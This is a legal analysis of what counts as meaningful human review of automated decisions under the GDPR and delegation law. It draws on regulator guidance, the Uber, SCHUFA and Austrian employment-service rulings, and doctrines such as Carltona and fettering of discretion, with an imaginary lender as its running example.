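The EDPS is more favourable to sampling. It accepts that reviewing every decision in real time is often impractical at high volumes, and calls sampling a pragmatic tool. Its main reservations are that reviewers look at sampled decisions after they have taken effect, when the harm may already have happened, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices.

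A hypothetical example shows how large the second problem could be. Suppose 200 of the lender's 10,000 monthly refusals (2%) are wrong, and reviewers check a random 500 (5%). If they catch every error in that sample, they will find about 10 wrong refusals, leaving about 190 applicants with wrong refusals that nobody has read. The lender learns something useful about its software, but the review doesn't help those 190 applicants that month.

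Random samples also tend to miss errors that affect a small group. If 100 of the refused applicants were recent immigrants, a 5% sample would include about five of them, too few to reveal much. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also wants organisations to use the findings to improve the system and train reviewers, and to be open about their sampling methods.

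The lender could deal with the timing problem by holding back the sampled refusals until a clerk had read them. That would add human involvement to those 500 decisions but not to the other 9,500.

The AP made a similar division in its advice on tax. The tax administration's software applies selection rules to every return and sends some returns to officials. The official checks whether the assumption behind the selection, such as that people who have just bought their first home often make mistakes, holds for that taxpayer. The AP considered the resulting assessments to be outside Article 22, as long as the official understood the rule.

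The returns that no official handled led to solely automated assessments, even though officials worked on the selected returns. The AP considered these automated assessments lawful because Dutch law allows public bodies to automate decisions that are not based on profiling, and the assessments simply followed the taxpayer's return and facts the tax administration already had. It also considered the safeguards in general administrative law sufficient.

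A lender could copy this arrangement. Clerks would handle the doubtful applications, and the software would decide the rest under one of the GDPR's exceptions, with review on request. The head of credit could sample both sets of decisions for quality control.

### Practical power or seniority?

A common reading of these texts is that authority means practical power, not seniority. The point about seniority is well supported, since none of the three regulators sets a minimum grade for the reviewer, and the AP gave the job to the official handling the case.

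The ICO uses a manager in its example of meaningful human involvement. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and the HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO explains that the manager made the decision after a review. This explanation doesn't rely on the manager's title, and an HR manager is an obvious choice for an example about issuing a warning.

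The Dutch and British drafts call for permission as well as practical power. A clerk with no right to reverse refusals might still do so regularly because the team leader never checks. Neither regulator suggests that this practical power would be enough, and the lender could take it away as soon as someone noticed.

The AP's remarks on hierarchy also make rank indirectly relevant, because the same memo could give a clerk at one lender real power and a clerk at a stricter lender hardly any. The AP wants training to make reviewers confident that they can reject an outcome without negative consequences, rather than having the cases passed to someone more senior.

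The texts are less helpful when two people share a review. The AP describes a "team-in-the-loop", in which the people who decide cases work with colleagues who understand the algorithm. This divides the necessary knowledge among them and spreads the mental load of difficult decisions. The AP doesn't explain whether a clerk could do all the analysis while a team leader kept the power to decide. The regulators also don't discuss a clerk who can reverse decisions on small loans but not large ones. The ICO says the same person should both consider the data and have authority to alter the decision, which suggests that a purely formal countersignature isn't enough, but its criteria are non-exhaustive and still in draft.

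### Cost and vagueness

Reviewing every refusal takes 20 times as long as reviewing a 5% sample. The ICO offers no cheaper form of human involvement, but a lender that can't afford full review can follow the rules for solely automated decisions instead. The objection to the cost of full review is stronger in the EU, where those rules are stricter. The AP's summary of responses does not include cost, although several respondents had other complaints.

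Many of those complaints were about vagueness. Respondents asked the AP for clearer definitions, more legal interpretation and practical examples, and several wanted to know the legal status of the document. The AP had declined to suggest a standard amount of time for a review because the time needed depends on the context. None of the regulators sets a minimum override rate. The EDPS (2026) checklist for EU institutions is a self-assessment aid, not a compliance test.

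In its response to the Dutch consultation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) proposed that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". This wording is reasonable, but compliance would be about as hard to measure as under the AP's version.

Some vagueness is probably unavoidable. If regulators required reviewers to reverse 5% of decisions, for example, clerks with excellent software would have to reverse correct ones, and clerks with terrible software might stop when they reached 5%. But regulators could be more definite about arrangements that an organisation can put in writing, such as whether a compulsory countersignature disqualifies a clerk as a reviewer, or whether the clerk's bonus may depend on how many reversed refusals end in default. The lender could then settle those terms before hiring its clerks, instead of learning during an investigation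 that they had never counted as reviewers.

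## What courts and fines have turned on

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the ride-hailing company Uber had closed three drivers' accounts by solely automated decisions, although Uber said that two employees had approved each closure. Two years earlier, a lower court had accepted much the same explanation from Uber.

### Uncontested reviewers

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its rival Ola. In one, Uber had accused four drivers of fraud and closed their accounts. The drivers wanted their accounts back and an explanation of how Uber had reached its decisions. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision, so both claims depended on whether a human had been involved.

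Uber said that its software looked for signs of fraud and a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and the team's own knowledge and experience. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's summary, Uber closed an account only if two members of the team agreed. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, another case summary, says the two belonged to the operational risk team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

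The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention and rejected the drivers' claims. But it never tested Uber's account. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that the drivers did not contest it, and that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The scholars still thought the case was clear-cut, because a whole team had made the decisions.

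A few weeks earlier, the same court had reached the opposite result for six other drivers. Uber did not appear, and on 24 February the court issued a default judgment that the dismissals were solely automated. It ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers and pay €150,000, according to ITV's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021). Uber said it had not known about the case because the drivers' union had failed to follow the proper procedure. Neither judgment shows much about what Uber's reviewers could do, because in each case one side did not challenge the other's account.

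In the Ola case, the company's system took money from drivers for rides it classed as invalid, without any human review. The court held that these penalties affected drivers significantly and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind them. The drivers' claims about several other Ola systems, including the one that assigned trips, failed because the drivers had not proved that the effects were serious enough. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, two organisations supporting the drivers complained that the judgments put the burden of proof on the drivers.

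### The same reviewers on appeal

The four drivers with closed accounts appealed, and this time the human involvement was in dispute. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling of 4 April 2023, describes the same arrangement as before, in which software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud and two members of the risk team made the final decision. The protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud.

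On paper, these reviewers had considerable power. If Uber needed both of them to agree before closing an account, either could keep it open by refusing. That is more power than the clerk at the imaginary lender has, because the team leader must sign every reversal the clerk makes.

Uber did not persuade the court in the cases of three of the four drivers. It had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the team worked in Kraków, and Uber had not shown that its investigations were "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

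The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, and nobody disputed that. The court thought the interview made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

An interview is good evidence that a person took part, but weaker evidence that they had authority to change the decision. The interviewer could have had no power to stop the account from being closed. A reviewer who never speaks to the driver could still find a mistake in the trip records and keep the account open. The court seems to have treated contact with the driver as a sign that someone had looked at the case for themselves, which is reasonable when the company offers little other evidence.

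The main change between 2021 and 2023 was in the proof the court required. In 2021, a general description of the team's role was enough. On appeal in 2023, Uber needed to show what the team had done in these drivers' cases, or at least that it sometimes made a difference in others.

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the appeal judgments, takes its standard for reviewers' authority and competence from the Article 29 Working Party. Evidence of training would have helped Uber show that its reviewers were competent, but it would not have shown what they contributed, which BDK Advokati say Uber had not explained. Neither BDK Advokati nor WageIndicator reports any finding about the reviewers' grade.

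Uber then lost again over the same drivers' right to information. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling in two drivers' cases and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Those penalties were for withholding the explanation, so they do not show how much a court would make a company pay for using a reviewer who had no power to change a decision.

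### The fine of 2026

The largest penalty connected with human review is a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber, which the Dutch data protection authority (AP) announced on 21 August 2026. The fine was for deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The AP took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

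When it fined Uber, the AP found that there had been no human review at all, whereas the appeal judgment concerned reviewers whose role was symbolic. The French data protection authority (CNIL), which worked with the AP on the case, refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

The appeal and the AP's findings also concerned different decisions. The appeal was about permanent closures for fraud, for which Uber had its two-person team. The AP's findings, as CNIL summarises them, cover temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. So Uber could have had real reviewers in Kraków and still have broken the law whenever its software suspended a driver before a reviewer opened the file.

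The AP treated Uber's automated account suspensions as decisions in their own right, even though a person might review them soon afterwards, because a suspended driver's income through Uber stopped at once. Uber could argue that the reviewer makes the decision that matters. But *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. A bank that lets software freeze accounts overnight for a clerk to review in the morning may have the same problem.

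Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also argued that the fine was disproportionate because few drivers were affected (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud.

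Reports differ on whether Uber denies ever having closed accounts permanently through automated systems alone. According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, the company said it "no longer" did this, which suggests that it once did. Sterling reports that Uber denied ever doing it. The difference could be a matter of paraphrase, but it concerns the only permanent closures in the AP's findings, so the appeal may have to settle it.

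The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers about the automated decisions, and the published summaries give a single amount for both violations. Rijo puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. As of 8 October 2026, Uber had stopped the violations and appealed, and there was no final judicial decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

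### A person who follows the score

An organisation can avoid Uber's mistake by having a person review every decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled on that arrangement on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau.

SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells the score to banks, whose employees then decide on the application. On the traditional view, the bank makes the decision with human involvement, and SCHUFA could say that it only supplies information.

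The Court held that the score was itself a solely automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a Dutch legal analysis, sets out the Court's three steps. First, the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Second, the calculation was plainly automated profiling. Third, the score affected the applicant significantly, because an inadequate score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases.

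The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have to give one, because it would not have decided anything, and the bank could not give one, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The bank's employees may have had full formal authority to approve a loan despite a poor score. That would have made no difference if they almost never used it, so nobody had to show that they lacked it. Giving the decision to someone more senior would not have changed this. If the imaginary lender bought its scores from a bureau and its head of credit followed them as faithfully as the clerks did, the bureau's score would still be decisive.

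The reasoning applies less well to a lender that calculates its own scores, because the same company refuses the applicant and can explain the score. A court could still apply the broader point that a decision doesn't stop being automated because someone formally adopts it, but the argument about the missing explanation would be weaker.

SCHUFA leaves open how to tell clerks who follow the score without thinking from clerks whose software is nearly always right. The Court did not have to decide this, because the German court that referred the case had described the bank's conduct as largely determined by the score. Çapkurt points out that applicants and judges will struggle to show that a score largely determined a decision where an organisation is less open about how its staff use it.

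The ruling alarmed the Dutch government, which uses risk scores to choose whom to check. In March 2024, Pels Rijcken, the state's law firm, advised that choosing someone for an extra check on the basis of profiling was probably itself a solely automated decision. On that view, the decision has already been made by the time an official handles the case. In October, the AP came to the opposite conclusion because an official handles the case, and the cabinet followed its advice. Çapkurt thinks the AP's position is questionable, so an organisation that adopts it is taking some risk.

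### Instructions and training

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which affected the support they could expect. The AMS had a better answer than the German bank because advisers were to keep the final say over the grouping, and it relied on instructions and training to stop them from simply adopting the system's result.

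In August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority banned the system with effect from January 2021 because it feared that advisers would routinely adopt the results. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. In its view, the advisers still made the decisions, and the possibility that some of them might follow the computer uncritically did not make the decisions solely automated.

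Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA. It held that the calculation could itself be the prohibited decision if the computer's result determined the group in practice, even though the advisers had the right to the final say and regardless of their instructions. The court sent the case back because the lower court had not established enough facts to decide whether it did.

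This weakens the memo from the head of credit, which is also an instruction. After the Austrian ruling, a court would ask whether clerks use the power the memo gives them. Training is still some evidence, since a clerk who has never learned what the score leaves out is unlikely to depart from it, but it shows only what the organisation hoped its staff would do.

Before an automated system launches, an employer or agency can write instructions and train reviewers, but it has no record of how they behave in practice. A trial could supply one if the organisation tracked how often reviewers disagreed with the system and why. Without that record, the court has to predict how reviewers will behave.

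### Lecturers and exam software

The Portuguese data protection authority, the CNPD, looked more directly at the people supposed to decide. In 2021 it examined a higher education institution's plan to use Respondus, software that monitors students during online exams. The software scored each student's behaviour for signs of possible cheating, and lecturers would decide how to respond.

A lecturer is about as well placed as a reviewer can be, because they know the subject, have recognised authority over the exam, and have no obvious superior whose permission they need to ignore a suspicious score. If a reviewer's position were enough, this arrangement should have passed easily.

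The CNPD objected that the lecturers had no guidance on interpreting the scores and no criteria for making consistent decisions. Expertise in chemistry, for example, does not help a lecturer judge whether a student who keeps looking to the left is cheating or looking out of a window. The CNPD thought the lack of guidance and criteria could lead to discrimination, and to lecturers routinely confirming the software's results.

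The decision concerned a risk, and the CNPD had no record of lecturers confirming false accusations. It is also slightly in tension with the Austrian case, where instructions were not enough. The two are compatible if guidance is necessary but doesn't prove anything by itself. Reviewers need guidance to judge the output properly, but they may still defer to the output once they have it.

Italian courts have made a similar demand in broader terms. In cases about software that assigned teachers to schools, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, held in December 2019 that a human must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or refute it. It did not require that person to be a head of department. Earlier that year, it had noted that such systems call for technical, computing and statistical skills as well as legal ones (Biber 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*).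 Few officials of any grade have all of these skills, so assigning a more senior reviewer would not have solved the problem.

### Whether rank has decided a case

None of these courts or authorities rejected a reviewer for being too junior or accepted one for being senior.

| Case | Supposed reviewers | What the organisation relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber closures, district court, March 2021 | Two risk-team employees | Uncontested account of protocols and joint decisions | Human involvement accepted |
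| Uber closures, appeal, April 2023 | The same team | Much the same account, now disputed | Rejected for three drivers, accepted for the one Uber interviewed |
| Uber fine, August 2026 | None, according to the AP | Uber says its policies include human review | Solely automated; under appeal |
| SCHUFA, December 2023 | Bank employees | The bank's formal decision | Score counts as the decision if the bank draws strongly on it |
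| Austrian employment service, December 2023 | Advisers | Final say, instructions and training | Sent back for findings on actual influence |
| Portuguese exams, 2021 | Lecturers | Their power to decide on each case | Too little guidance to rely on |

That does not prove rank is irrelevant. Nobody seems to have argued that the risk team in Kraków was too junior to contradict Uber's software, or asked what happened to an employee who often did. A driver with evidence that managers punished reviewers for keeping accounts open would have a good argument that the reviewers' authority was only formal. But that argument would be about pressure rather than rank, because a manager under the same pressure from a director could be just as ineffective.

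The cases are also weak evidence of how courts view seniority. Organisations tend to assign this work to front-line staff, so judges have had few chances to consider a head of credit who reviews refusals personally. SCHUFA suggests that such a person's seniority would make no difference if they followed the score almost every time. Cases about officials who act in a superior's name concern a separate issue, whether the reviewer had the legal power to decide.

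### Who has to prove it

The GDPR makes an organisation responsible for demonstrating that it complies. This helps an individual who brings a civil case, but in the first Uber judgment the drivers still had to dispute Uber's account before Uber had to support it. They did dispute it on appeal, and Uber's failure to explain what its employees had contributed then counted against it.

That division makes sense because the company holds nearly all the evidence. A refused borrower can say that the reply came within four seconds, or that nobody asked about an obvious error, but can't show what the clerk saw on screen or find out how many other refusals the clerk reversed that month.

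No court has set out a complete list of the records a company needs. The Amsterdam appeal ruling points to evidence from individual cases, such as which facts the reviewer considered beyond the software's signal and whether they contacted the person affected. It also suggests that examples and totals from other cases would help. For the lender, that means being able to show that a clerk opened the file before the refusal went out and that clerks have reversed other refusals. SCHUFA and the Austrian ruling make the totals more important, because the totals help show whether staff ever depart from the score.

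The memo and the training records still belong in the file as evidence that the clerk had permission and some of the necessary knowledge. But Uber also had protocols, and it required two people to agree. A lender that produces only documents written before the decision is asking the court to assume that its clerks followed them.

Records of individual reviews can also mislead. If clerks must tick a box marked "I considered all relevant information" before the next case appears, the lender will have 10,000 ticks a month without knowing whether they are true. Short notes of what the clerk checked are more convincing, particularly if they differ from case to case.

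Refused applicants face another obstacle in reaching these records, because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the right to information about a decision's logic as covering only solely automated decisions. The lender can therefore answer a request by saying that a clerk was involved. The applicant may need the information to show that the clerk's part was a formality, and may have to sue to find out whether anyone really looked at the file. Metikoš criticises this reading as too narrow and prefers that of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted such a request although the decision was not fully automated.

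## How the right to decide is passed down

Governments faced the lender's problem long before software. Parliament gives a minister a power that applies to thousands of cases, more than the minister can read. The usual answer is delegation, in which someone more junior decides in the minister's name and the minister stays responsible. Judges have spent decades working out how far down a power can be delegated, so this is the area where the law is most likely to set a minimum rank, if it sets one anywhere.

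### A wartime factory

During the Second World War, British regulations allowed the Commissioners of Works to requisition property. The Minister of Works and Planning was First Commissioner. When the government took over a factory, the owner, Carltona Ltd, objected because an assistant secretary, a civil servant in the ministry, had made the decision rather than the minister.

The Court of Appeal rejected the objection in 1943. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", a passage that Lord Kerr quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). There had been thousands of requisitions, and the minister could not be expected to consider each one. Under what lawyers now call the Carltona principle, an official's decision is legally the minister's own.

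The same problem of volume would leave the lender's head of credit 3.6 seconds for each refusal. But volume explains only why somebody else has to decide. Lord Greene also relied on the minister's duty to answer to Parliament for whatever officials did under the minister's authority.

Lord Greene said a minister would have to answer to Parliament for giving an important matter to an official "of such junior standing" that nobody could expect competent work. He treated low rank as a sign of possible incompetence and left the remedy to politicians.

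### How junior is too junior

Judges have since taken over some of that supervision. In the England and Wales High Court's *R (Chief Constable of the West Midlands Police) v Gonzales & Ors* (2002), the police had applied for five anti-social behaviour orders, which restrict a person's conduct. A superintendent made the applications, but a sergeant carried out the required consultation beforehand. A district judge dismissed all five applications because, in his view, nobody below superintendent could carry out the consultation or make the applications.

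The High Court disagreed. A chief constable had to choose somebody suitable, and judges could step in if the choice was irrational, but a judge who fixed a minimum rank would be legislating. Lord Justice Sedley listed reasons for preferring one officer to another, including skills, contacts, experience and availability. The sergeant's rank was no obstacle, but he left open whether a lack of authorisation would have been. The superintendent had been unable to confirm that anyone had authorised the sergeant to consult on the chief constable's behalf.

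Other judges have paid more attention to seniority. *Delegation of Functions* (Hutchings, 2016), a barrister's review of the case law, describes a 2007 ruling about a protester in Parliament Square, in which the court said that how senior an official must be depends on the kind of power being used. In 2014, judges applied that test to a police decision to keep a sex offender under indefinite notification requirements, and held that a superintendent was senior enough. Hutchings infers that a lower rank might not have been. He also points out that judges could be criticised for finding limits in statutes that don't mention any.

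The Home Office used both rank and personal selection when it let immigration inspectors issue notices of intention to deport. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Immigration Appeal Tribunal, ex parte Oladehinde* (1990), the department required at least the grade of inspector but authorised only 14 of the 52 inspectors. The two inspectors whose decisions were challenged had 24 and 22 years' experience. A minister still reconsidered each case before anyone signed a deportation order. The House of Lords accepted the arrangement.

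Some powers can't be passed down. In 1973 the government detained Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. A junior minister signed the order, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered the case. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the order was invalid because the Secretary of State had to make the decision personally, and it quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. The court reasoned that the legislation dealt separately with making an order and signing it, and allowed junior ministers only to sign. It also took into account that indefinite detention was an exceptionally serious matter.

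The court in Adams also took workload into account. Merlyn Rees, a later Secretary of State, had considered every such order personally, so the task was evidently manageable. By contrast, judges had earlier let junior ministers set minimum terms for life prisoners, partly because there were 274 such cases in 1990. Critics of the Adams ruling, including a former attorney general, argued that it threatened the ordinary working of government.

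On this reasoning, a legislature can expect the top person to decide when the cases are grave and few. The lender's 10,000 refusals are too many to meet that description. At a request rate of 0.6%, the head of credit could handle every review personally, but that would not mean the law required it.

Sedley also reasoned that if Parliament gives a power to the head of a hierarchy, such as a chief constable, it probably expects subordinates to use it. But if it names a medical officer or an inspector, it has probably chosen that person for their professional qualifications, and nobody else should decide. This distinction fits modern review laws rather well, including California's rule that only a clinician may refuse care on medical grounds.

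### "The one who decides must hear"

American judges started instead with what the person at the top had to do. The Morgan cases concerned agencies that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The Secretary of Agriculture could set their maximum charges after a full hearing. An examiner collected the evidence, an acting secretary listened to the oral argument, and the Secretary, Henry Wallace, signed the order. The agencies alleged that Wallace had not heard or read any of the evidence or argument.

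In 1936 the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that whoever makes the decision must first consider the evidence and the arguments. Otherwise, the hearing would be meaningless. The Court still allowed an examiner to take the evidence and subordinates to sift and analyse it.

In practice this did not require much. Wallace testified that he had read parts of the enormous record, read the agencies' briefs and talked to his staff. When the case returned in 1938, the Court was willing to assume that he had understood the evidence well enough. It still struck down the order, because the agencies had never had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's claims.

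The dispute came back in 1941, after the agencies had questioned the Secretary at length about how he had reached a later order. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened, because nobody may cross-examine a judge about how much of the file the judge read, and he thought administrators deserved the same respect. American courts have since generally refused to probe an official's reasoning without strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour.

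The presumption is practical, because without it every disappointed applicant could make the decision-maker testify. But it suits a cabinet secretary who publishes long findings better than a clerk who clicks "uphold" 300 times a day and writes nothing. It is also close to the opposite of the Amsterdam appeal ruling, in which Uber lost because it had not explained what its employees contributed. A court may not have to choose between the two approaches, because it can learn from a time log that a clerk had a file open for four seconds, without questioning the clerk about their thoughts.

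English judges have reached a similar compromise on how much a decision-maker must read. Hutchings describes a council cabinet that required all newly licensed taxis to be wheelchair accessible, on a committee's recommendation. The Court of Appeal held in 2011 that the cabinet didn't need to consider every detail, but that somebody had to show it the main lines of the debate, which nobody had done. In another case, a council's legal officers checked the drafting of a traffic order without considering whether the order was a good idea. The judge quashed the order, even assuming the officers had the power to approve it.

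That leaves some room for a clerk and a team leader to share a review. A team leader who reads a fair summary of the clerk's reasons, including the case against reversing the refusal, could plausibly be deciding, but one who only checks that the clerk has filled in every box is doing what the legal officers did. But these rules are for public bodies, and California's definition of human involvement still seems to require the person with authority to do the analysis.

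### Delegation on paper

The Carltona principle requires no document, but other systems rely more on written delegation. In an opinion on the federal housing department, the US Department of Justice considered that the department's head could delegate powers to senior officers and had to do so, because Congress had given the head nearly all of the department's powers.

The Netherlands has detailed rules on what such documents must contain. Dutch law defines a mandate as the power to take decisions in the name of a public authority. KCBR's *Handreiking Mandaat* (2014), a guide for ministry staff, explains that a general mandate must be in writing. The minister stays responsible for the decisions and keeps control over how officials make them.

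A mandate must also have clear limits. Many ministries used to exclude from their mandates any decisions that might have political, administrative or social consequences. In 2013 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, held such a clause invalid because officials couldn't tell from it which decisions they could make. Some ministries then deleted the clause and relied on officials to recognise politically sensitive cases and escalate them in time.

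The Dutch intelligence service's mandate order, AIVD (2024), sets both precise and vague limits. Directors can commit up to €2 million per transaction, unit heads up to €250,000 and approved team heads up to €50,000. But officials may not use their mandate in cases that involve considerations of principle, exceptional political risk or other special circumstances. A higher manager or the director-general decides those cases. These exceptions look nearly as vague as the phrase the Council of State rejected.

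Officials at the AIVD must also follow general and specific instructions from anyone above them in the hierarchy. This continuing control is awkward for a reviewer. A clerk with a valid written power to reverse refusals could be instructed not to use it for a certain group of applicants, even though the written power remained in place.

Rank matters more in Dutch law after somebody objects to a decision. The official who made the original decision may not decide the objection, and the courts have extended the ban to anyone who works under that official. According to KCBR, a subordinate's decision would not fit the purpose of the objection stage, which is to reconsider the case. The law doesn't require the second official to outrank the first.

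This rule could be difficult to apply to automated decisions, because it isn't obvious who made them. If a department's refusals go out automatically under its director's mandate, the director may count as having made them, in which case nobody on the director's staff could decide an objection. A lender that voluntarily copied the rule would have the same problem with refusals issued in the name of the head of credit. The head of credit's own staff couldn't review them on request, but a clerk in a separate complaints department could.

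The mandate order of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) separates original decisions from decisions on objections. One directorate handles complaints and can impose fines of up to €5,000, while the legal directorate decides objections. The legal directorate can also impose fines, so in those cases the separation has to be between people rather than directorates.

### Officials who may not depart from a policy

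English law has a rule against fettering discretion. If Parliament gives an official a choice, the official may not give up that choice by treating a policy or someone else's opinion as binding.

In the clearest example, the Minister of Housing and Local Government had a policy of refusing permission to dig for minerals on certain land whenever the Minister of Agriculture objected. The housing minister had full formal authority to decide, but according to Hutchings, the judge quashed one of these refusals because the minister had fettered himself so far that he had not really made the decision.

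A government department that handles many similar applications may adopt a firm rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say. The House of Lords gave this reason in the British Oxygen case of 1970, when it upheld a ministry's refusal to pay investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each.

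An instruction to follow a score looks much like the housing minister's policy. If a council tells its caseworkers to refuse every applicant who scores below 500, the software in effect decides those cases, as the Minister of Agriculture did under that policy. In a related argument about delegation, Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* warns that a court might find it unlawful if a computer appears to have taken the decision.

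The best case against that conclusion involves the Audit Commission, which graded English councils and automatically rated a council "weak" if another inspectorate gave its social services zero stars. Cirell and Bennett (2005), in *Curtain falls on Ealing review*, explain that the London borough of Ealing had earned enough points to be "good" but dropped two grades because of this rule. Community Care reported at the time that a High Court judge held that the commission had failed to "apply its own mind".

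The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 2005. According to Hutchings, Ealing had accepted that the commission could use the inspectorate's scores, and the scoring system was transparent and objective. The commission had therefore adopted the inspectorate's weightings as its own when it made the rule. An organisation can apparently exercise its judgement once, when it chooses a scoring system, and then apply the result automatically.

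How much this helps a council with a credit-style score depends on whether the council understands what it has adopted. A council can read a published table of weightings and agree with it, but it can't do that as easily with a model that the supplier keeps secret or can't explain. The commission was also grading organisations under its own scheme, whereas a caseworker may be applying a statute that calls for a judgement about one family's circumstances.

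A power to depart from another body's decisions can also be enough, even if it is never used. London's council once licensed cinemas to show any film that the British Board of Film Censors had passed. The council had never banned a film the board had passed, but its rules allowed it to, and in 1976 the Court of Appeal accepted this as sufficient control. In SCHUFA, by contrast, the bank's formal freedom to ignore a credit score carried little weight because the bank hardly ever used it. A reviewer who never overrides the system might therefore satisfy the English rule on delegation, while the decision still counts as solely automated under the GDPR.

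The fettering rule doesn't require every clerk to have discretion. Somebody in the ministry had to consider British Oxygen's argument, but it didn't have to be the first person who opened the letter. A council could probably forbid front-line reviewers to depart from the score without breaking the rule, as long as they had to escalate unusual cases to somebody who could. But the front-line reviewers would not have the authority that Colorado's law or the ICO's draft guidance requires a reviewer to have.

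Quotas are a harder case. Suppose a manager lets each clerk reverse no more than 2% of refusals. A clerk who reviews 500 refusals a month can reverse ten, and has no discretion after that. The eleventh applicant with a good argument is refused because of other people's cases, which is difficult to reconcile with a willingness to listen.

### What an official has to find out

An official can be free to reject a score but have no idea whether to trust it. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) addresses this problem with a duty to inquire from a 1976 case about grammar schools.

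The newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, had decided to keep its grammar schools, but the education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers.

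Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation has a similar duty, which covers the system as well as the applicant. The public body should make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much it must do depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the output. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a law firm's advice to councils, applies the same duty to the data behind a system, and warns that a council may struggle if it can't explain where important inputs came from or how good they are.

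This argument is separate from fettering. Caseworkers who were never ordered to follow the score could still breach the duty if their employer had never checked how often the score was wrong. A body could also test its software thoroughly but then act unlawfully by forbidding anyone to depart from the score.

The weak point is enforcement because, as Huq acknowledges, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether this standard is demanding enough for AI. Huq thinks it is adequate, because a system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision once officials rely on it heavily. That seems right for a body that has made no inquiries, but one that has read the supplier's brochure and run one small trial might well survive a legal challenge.

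The duty also seems easy to divide between people. A technical team could test the system once and give every caseworker the main findings, such as the groups for which it makes the most mistakes, so that caseworkers don't waste effort repeating the tests. But a director who signs decisions without seeing the findings is no better informed than a caseworker who hasn't seen them, and would have more decisions to defend.

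### Delegation inside a firm

A private lender's powers start with its board, which passes them down through resolutions, job descriptions and signing limits. Typically, a clerk might approve loans up to $5,000, a team leader up to $50,000 and the head of credit anything larger. The lender does not have to follow the Carltona principle or the Dutch mandate rules.

Signing limits protect the firm's money, so they usually restrict approvals but not refusals. If the software refuses a $20,000 loan, a clerk with a lower limit can let the refusal stand but can't reverse it, because that would mean approving a loan above the limit. A lender that wants clerks to be able to reverse the software's decisions needs to check its signing limits as well as its memo on overrides.

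Agency law, which determines when one person's acts bind another, gives outsiders some protection. An employee has actual authority if the firm has granted it, expressly or by implication, and apparent authority if the firm's own conduct leads an outsider to believe that the firm has granted it. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), an English court made a company pay architects whom one of its directors had hired, because the board had let him act as managing director although it had never appointed him.

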